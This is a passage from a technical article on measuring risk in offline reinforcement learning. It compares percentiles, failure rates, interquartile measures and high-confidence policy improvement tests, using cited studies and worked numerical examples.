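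The rule can also give too large an error when the data are far from normal. MOReL, which uses a learned model to generate extra training data, usually drove the simulated plant to the edge of its operating range. On 13 of the 16 datasets, its tenth percentile was between −327.4 and −326.7, although the reported standard errors were as high as 11.9. When many policies fail with about the same score, the tenth percentile hardly changes, however much the better policies vary.

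Resampling whole seeds instead of single measurements would account for the dependence. Agarwal and colleagues resample complete runs in this way to obtain confidence intervals for averages. But resampling seeds can't reveal a failure that didn't occur in any of them, so five seeds would still be too few to estimate the tail.

### Tenth percentiles without means

In 2022, Swazinna and colleagues argued that the mean is a much less appropriate measure than the tenth percentile, because it doesn't reflect the risk of picking a policy far below average. They therefore listed only tenth percentiles in their table, which makes one result hard to interpret. WSBC scored −243 on data from the mediocre baseline with 60% random actions, compared with −68.9 at 40% and −62.9 at 80%.

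The standard error of 1 suggests that nearly all the policies scored about −243, or that the number is a misprint. If a tenth of them had scored −243 and the rest about −65, the standard deviation would be about 53, and by the 1.7 rule, an error of 1 would require more than 8,000 measurements. Reporting the mean next to the percentile would have shown whether a few policies failed or nearly all of them did.

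Neither study's tables include means, so they don't show whether the mean would have ranked the methods differently. The two measures did rank methods differently on the larger helicopter datasets of Simão and colleagues, where RaMDP had a higher mean than SPIBB with the neural estimate of the baseline, but not a higher tenth percentile.

### Failures that the standard deviation misses

A normal distribution was a doubtful assumption for trained networks in any case. When Tanaka and Mahmood tested the scores of two common online algorithms, PPO and SAC, on each of their 59 tasks, about 68% of the distributions departed significantly from normality. Many were skewed or had two peaks, one for successes and one for failures.

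The usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the 30% of PPO runs that failed to swing up a pendulum, because the distribution of scores had two peaks. If 30% of runs score 0 and 70% score 1, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the band extends down only to 0.24 and excludes the failures. With only two possible scores, this happens whenever fewer than half of the runs fail. A band of two standard deviations excludes the failures if they make up less than 20% of runs.

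Tanaka and Mahmood propose a range between percentiles instead, which they call min-max IPR-90:

(95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Where the limits are unknown, they use the highest and lowest scores observed. A group of failed runs widens this range once the group exceeds 5% of all runs. They chose 5% as a compromise because a lower percentile would depend on one or two extreme runs.

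They also compared PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which plan with a learned model, on 48 of the tasks. Scores are percentages of the possible range, averaged over tasks. Each run's performance is its average return over all of training.

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28.1 | 26.8 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Fifth percentile | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| Min-max IPR-90 (21 tasks) | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |

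PPO has a higher mean than SAC but a lower fifth percentile, and the same is true of TD-MPC2 compared with TD-MPC. In the last 100,000 steps of training, TD-MPC2's mean is still 0.6 points higher than TD-MPC's and its fifth percentile is 2.9 points lower, but SAC is ahead of PPO on both measures. These are online methods, so the results don't show how an unlucky dataset affects performance.

The range covers only 21 tasks because Tanaka and Mahmood left out every task on which at least one algorithm's 95th percentile was below 200 points out of 1,000. An algorithm that always fails would look reliable because its range is very narrow. In their Atari results, DQN and its successor Rainbow have similar ranges, at 17.4% and 14.3%, but Rainbow's fifth percentile is 48.8 and DQN's is 11.1. The range measures only consistency, so someone worried about bad runs should look at the lower percentile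 itself.

Tanaka and Mahmood admit that the accuracy of their measure depends on the number of runs, but argue that it describes even five runs more faithfully than a standard deviation does. This is true of the five observed runs, but if 30% of all runs fail, there is a 17% chance that five runs include no failure, and then no summary of them can show the risk.

### What common measures do with the worst runs

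Much deep reinforcement learning research uses measures that resist outliers, which can remove the bad runs along with the noise. The interquartile mean that Agarwal and colleagues recommend discards the top and bottom 25% of runs and averages the rest. It ranks algorithms more stably from few runs than the median does, which is useful for comparing agents that play video games, because a failed run there does no harm.

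Chan and colleagues measure consistency by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Their "risk across runs" covers the lower tail, which this range leaves out. In their experiments, SAC and TD3, another online algorithm, had similar median performance on simulated robots, but SAC did better on every reliability measure during training. Chan and colleagues had 30 runs per robot task but only 5 per Atari game, where the worst 20% is a single run. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* also uses the interquartile range to measure consistency between training runs, and one bad run in ten would not affect it.

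The *median absolute deviation* is the median distance of the values from their median. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) apply it to repeated episodes of one policy and subtract a multiple of it from the mean. Their motivating example is a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs 15% of the time. If all the superb breakfasts are equally good, the median absolute deviation is zero, so the burnt eggs lower the score only through the mean. The standard deviation, which they test as an alternative, would add a penalty.

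The differences are clearest for two hypothetical methods with 100 runs each. Method C scores 1 in 80 runs and −1 in the other 20, and method D always scores 0.9.

| Measure | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Interquartile mean | 1 | 0.9 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 10% | −1 | 0.9 |
| Average shortfall below a target of 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

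C ranks first by interquartile mean and looks perfectly consistent by both measures of spread, even though a fifth of its runs fail. The last row is the *optimality gap*, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend alongside the interquartile mean. It counts the failed runs but doesn't distinguish a few very bad runs from many mediocre ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend *performance profiles*, which keep all the runs. A profile plots, for every score, the share of runs that exceed it, so a reader can find any percentile on the curve. For C, the curve stays at 80% for every score from −1 up to 1, so the failures are obvious. But their profiles combine runs from many tasks. On a benchmark of 26 games with ten runs each, the lowest 1% is two or three of the 260 runs, all of which may come from the hardest game. A separate profile for each task avoids this, but Tanaka and Mahmood object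 that their comparison of PPO and SAC would then have required more than 100 charts.

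## Counting how often the new policy is worse than the baseline

A performance profile also shows how a method compares with the baseline policy. At the baseline's own score, the height of the curve is the share of runs that beat the baseline. The remaining runs, apart from exact ties, are worse, and their share is the *failure rate*:

failure rate = P( ρ(π, M\*) < ρ(π_b, M\*) )

The failure rate is the share of runs that perform worse than the baseline. It is at most 1% exactly when the first percentile, the performance level that marks off the worst 1% of runs, is at or above the baseline's performance. If some loss relative to the baseline is allowed, only runs that fall short by more than that loss count as failures. The criterion for safe policy improvement limits the share of such runs to δ.

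Researchers often set this limit well above 1%. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), which adds safety constraints to SPIBB, plots the improvement over the baseline beside the failure rate and allows failures in 10% of runs. Its two methods stayed within the limit at every dataset size. A method that fails in 4% of runs would also pass, even though its first percentile would be below the baseline.

### Equal failure rates, unequal losses

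Suppose two methods improve on the baseline by 0.5 in every successful run and fail equally often, but differ in how much they lose when they fail.

| | Method E | Method F |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Loss in a failed run | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| Mean improvement | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| First percentile, relative to the baseline | −0.01 | −3.0 |

E and F have the same failure rate, although E's failures hardly matter and F's could be disastrous. Their means differ by only 0.06, but their first percentiles are clearly different. In the earlier example with 1,000 runs, by contrast, method A had the same first percentile whether it failed in 30 runs or in 300, although its failure rate was 3% in one case and 30% in the other.

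If E and F failed in 0.5% of runs instead of 2%, neither measure would distinguish them, but the worst-1% average would. Counting only losses above 0.05 as failures would also distinguish them, because E's failure rate would drop to zero while F's stayed the same.

### Testing a policy before adopting it

High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), one of the methods in the 2019 grid experiments, aims to keep the failure rate below a chosen limit. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose the lowest acceptable performance, such as the baseline's, and the accepted probability δ of getting a policy below it. The method has four steps:

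1. Set aside four fifths of the recorded episodes for a safety test.
2. Use the other fifth to search for one candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the test episodes to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required performance. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", so that the baseline stays in use.

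The test covers a single candidate because each additional one gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. With two bad candidates, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ.

The test weights each recorded return by the product of π(a | x) / π_b(a | x) over all steps. This product can become very large. If the candidate gives each recorded action a probability of 0.9 and the baseline gave it 0.5, a ten-step episode has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate.

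Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound. A concentration inequality requires no false assumptions but gives a very conservative bound. A t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. A bootstrap estimates the distribution of that average by resampling the data. On skewed artificial data with a permitted error rate of 5%, the concentration inequality produced no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size. The t-test's error rate approached 5% as the sample size increased, and the bootstrap's was about 5% at all sample sizes.

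This caution requires more data. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the version with the concentration inequality never changed the policy when it had only 50 episodes, so its failure rate and its improvement were both zero. It found improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 if it also limited how far the candidate could move from the baseline.

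The group then ran the method repeatedly, using the policies it had accepted to collect new data. None of the accepted policies was unsafe in a small grid or in a marketing task based on real company data, and fewer than 0.6% were unsafe in Mountain Car, against a limit of 5%. The marketing result is weaker evidence than the others because it rests on only ten trials.

A test of this kind limits the size of losses as well as their frequency. If the estimate follows a normal distribution, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline passes a 5% test one time in 20. A candidate that is worse by one standard error of the estimate passes 0.4% of the time, and one that is worse by two standard errors passes about 0.01% of the time. Most bad policies that pass are therefore only slightly worse than the baseline. Basic RL has no such test to limit the size of its losses, so its failure rate alone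 is a less complete measure of risk. The test limits losses less when the test set is small, because one standard error can then be a large loss.

The 5% limit applies to each update separately. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over any number of rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ for k rounds. With δ = 5%, this cumulative limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it stops being useful within five months for a system that updates its policy every week.

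In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) also update repeatedly, but they test several candidates per round and deploy all that pass. They report an error rate well below 5%. Their correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of bad policies among those accepted. This is generally a weaker guarantee than a limit on the chance of accepting any bad policy.

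More recent methods still keep a fallback for candidates that fail. *SNPL* (2025) returns the baseline policy if no candidate's lower bounds pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the scheme to training with human feedback and assumes that "No Solution Found" is a safe outcome. This assumption is reasonable if an acceptable policy is already in use.

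### Keeping the baseline where the evidence is weak

HCPI accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the candidate policy keep the baseline's choice for some people and change it for others, much as SPIBB does for individual states and actions. The paper covers a single decision per person, such as whether to give a treatment, rather than a sequence of decisions.

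The method first finds the policy with the best estimated outcomes on the training data and all the policies that do nearly as well. If two of these policies disagree about whether to treat a person, the evidence is weak and the method may abstain. It scores an abstention as the average outcome of treating and not treating, plus a small bonus, so a larger bonus generally leads to more abstentions. It then uses the baseline's choice wherever it abstained and tests the resulting policy on held-out data.

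Copying the baseline makes the test easier to pass because people whom both policies treat the same way add no noise to the estimated difference. Suppose a new policy gains 0.5 per person for 10% of people and nothing for the rest. Its average improvement is 0.05 whether or not it treats the other 90% differently from the baseline, but the standard error of the estimate is about three times as large if it does.

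The method tries five bonuses, from 0 to 0.2, and returns the first policy whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero. To keep the total error probability at 5%, it allows each test 1%. The estimated improvement must therefore exceed 2.33 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single test.

Sawarni and colleagues evaluated the method on synthetic data with 200 to 5,000 samples. Each person has five random features between 0 and 1, and treatment helps if the first two add up to more than 1. Treating everyone or no one gives an average outcome of 0.5, while the optimal policy gives about 0.83. In separate experiments, they varied the noise and the gap between the baseline and the optimal policy. They reported three measures:

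- the mean gain in true value over the baseline
- the mistake rate, which is the share of runs that return a policy worse than the baseline
- the improvement rate, which is the share of runs that return a strictly better one

The mistake rate, also called the failure rate, is the share of runs in which the new policy performs worse than the baseline. The improvement rate is the share in which it performs better. In the remaining runs, performance doesn't change, usually because the method kept the baseline. Reporting both rates helps readers identify a method that is safe only because it rarely changes anything.

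The comparison included two versions of HCPI, one with a t-test and one with a more cautious bound, and a method that tests only the policy with the best estimated outcomes. With 500 samples or fewer, the single-policy method did best, probably in part because it runs one test instead of five. With 1,000 samples or more, the abstaining method had the highest improvement rate and the largest mean gain. Its mistake rate stayed at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions in total.

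There is less evidence for any single setting. The main text gives 100 repetitions per setting, but the appendix gives 500. Five mistakes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, and 25 in 500 with about 3% to 7%. The main text describes the gain as an average over accepted policies, whereas the appendix defines it over all runs. For example, a cautious method that changes the policy in a tenth of runs, and gains 0.2 when it does, has a mean gain of 0.2 by the first definition and 0.02 by the second.

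### Environments that change over time

HCPI assumes that the environment stays the same. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. The baseline's performance then changes too, so the new policy fails if it performs worse than the baseline would at the same point in the future. The first percentile of raw performance would be misleading here, since it can fall just because the environment has become harder for every policy.

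Their method, SPIN, estimates how a candidate would have performed in each past episode, fits a trend to these estimates and extends it into the future. SPIN adopts the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound for the existing policy. The group tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests vary with the seasons. Each cell of the table gives the mean improvement over the existing policy, followed by how often a worse policy was in use. The permitted rate was 5%.

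| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that ignores change | No safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62; 0.0% | 0.85; 0.0% | 0.73; 9.4% |
| 1 | 0.28; 4.7% | 0.12; 19.8% | 0.22; 37.6% |
| 2 | 0.21; 6.4% | 0.07; 15.3% | 0.16; 40.2% |
| 3 | 0.18; 6.6% | 0.07; 11.9% | 0.19; 38.6% |

At the highest speed, SPIN and the method without a test had almost the same mean improvement, but the method without a test used a policy worse than the baseline nearly six times as often. SPIN slightly exceeded its limit at the two higher speeds. Its confidence intervals are exact only with unlimited data, and reusing test data also adds some error.

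The middle column shows how a failure rate can mislead without a measure of improvement. The test that ignores change looks safer as the environment changes faster. Chandak and colleagues explain that faster change makes the test's estimates noisier, so it keeps the existing policy more often.

### Estimating the failure rate from noisy returns

The researchers could compare true performances in the recommender system. In their other task, a simulation of type 1 diabetes in which the patient's response to insulin changes over time, they could observe only the returns of individual simulated days. They ran one trial of the simulation for each of 1,000 settings of the method.

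Comparing noisy returns directly greatly overcounts failures. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 trials keep the existing policy and 300 adopt a new one. If each trial's return is compared with another return of the existing policy, about half of the 700 will look like failures by chance, which adds 35 percentage points to the failure rate. The helicopter experiments had the same problem, since the unchanged baseline appeared to outperform itself in about half of the tests.

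Chandak and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that a policy can't be worse than itself:

P(failure) = P(new policy is worse | policy changed) · P(policy changed)

The 700 unchanged trials now add no failures. For the other 300, the group compared the average return of the new policies in each episode with the average return of the existing one. Taken literally, this procedure counts either all of the new policies in an episode as failures or none. If 270 of the 300 return 0.5 more than the existing policy and 30 return 3.0 less, their average is higher than the existing policy's, so the estimated failure rate is zero, although the true rate is 3%. If the 30 return 5.0 less instead, the average is lower than the existing policy's and the estimate is 30%.

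By this measure, SPIN stayed near the 5% limit in the diabetes task, while the test that ignores change exceeded it for a similar improvement. The estimate can show a large difference between two methods but can't establish a rate of exactly 5%. Simulating each new policy repeatedly would allow separate comparisons, and is also necessary to estimate the first percentile, but it would take much more computing.

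### When to use which measure

The failure rate is the better choice when large and small losses have about the same consequence, for example when a company has to withdraw every update that performs worse than the old version. When many users train their own policies, it also predicts how many will get a policy worse than the baseline.

Counting failures is also more useful than the first percentile when runs are few and failures are common. If a method fails in 20% of runs, 50 runs are enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but far too few to estimate a first percentile. Researchers can also average failure rates across environments with different reward scales without normalization.

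The first percentile is the better choice when there are enough runs to estimate it and the size of the loss matters, as in medical treatment or controlling machinery. Small measurement errors also tend to distort it less than they distort the failure rate, as in the helicopter experiments.

When failures are rarer than 1%, researchers can report the failure rate together with the average loss in the failed runs. Method F fails in 0.5% of runs, so 1,000 runs would contain about five failures, each with a loss of 3.0. Five values are too few to estimate the average precisely when losses vary, but they are enough to distinguish F from E.
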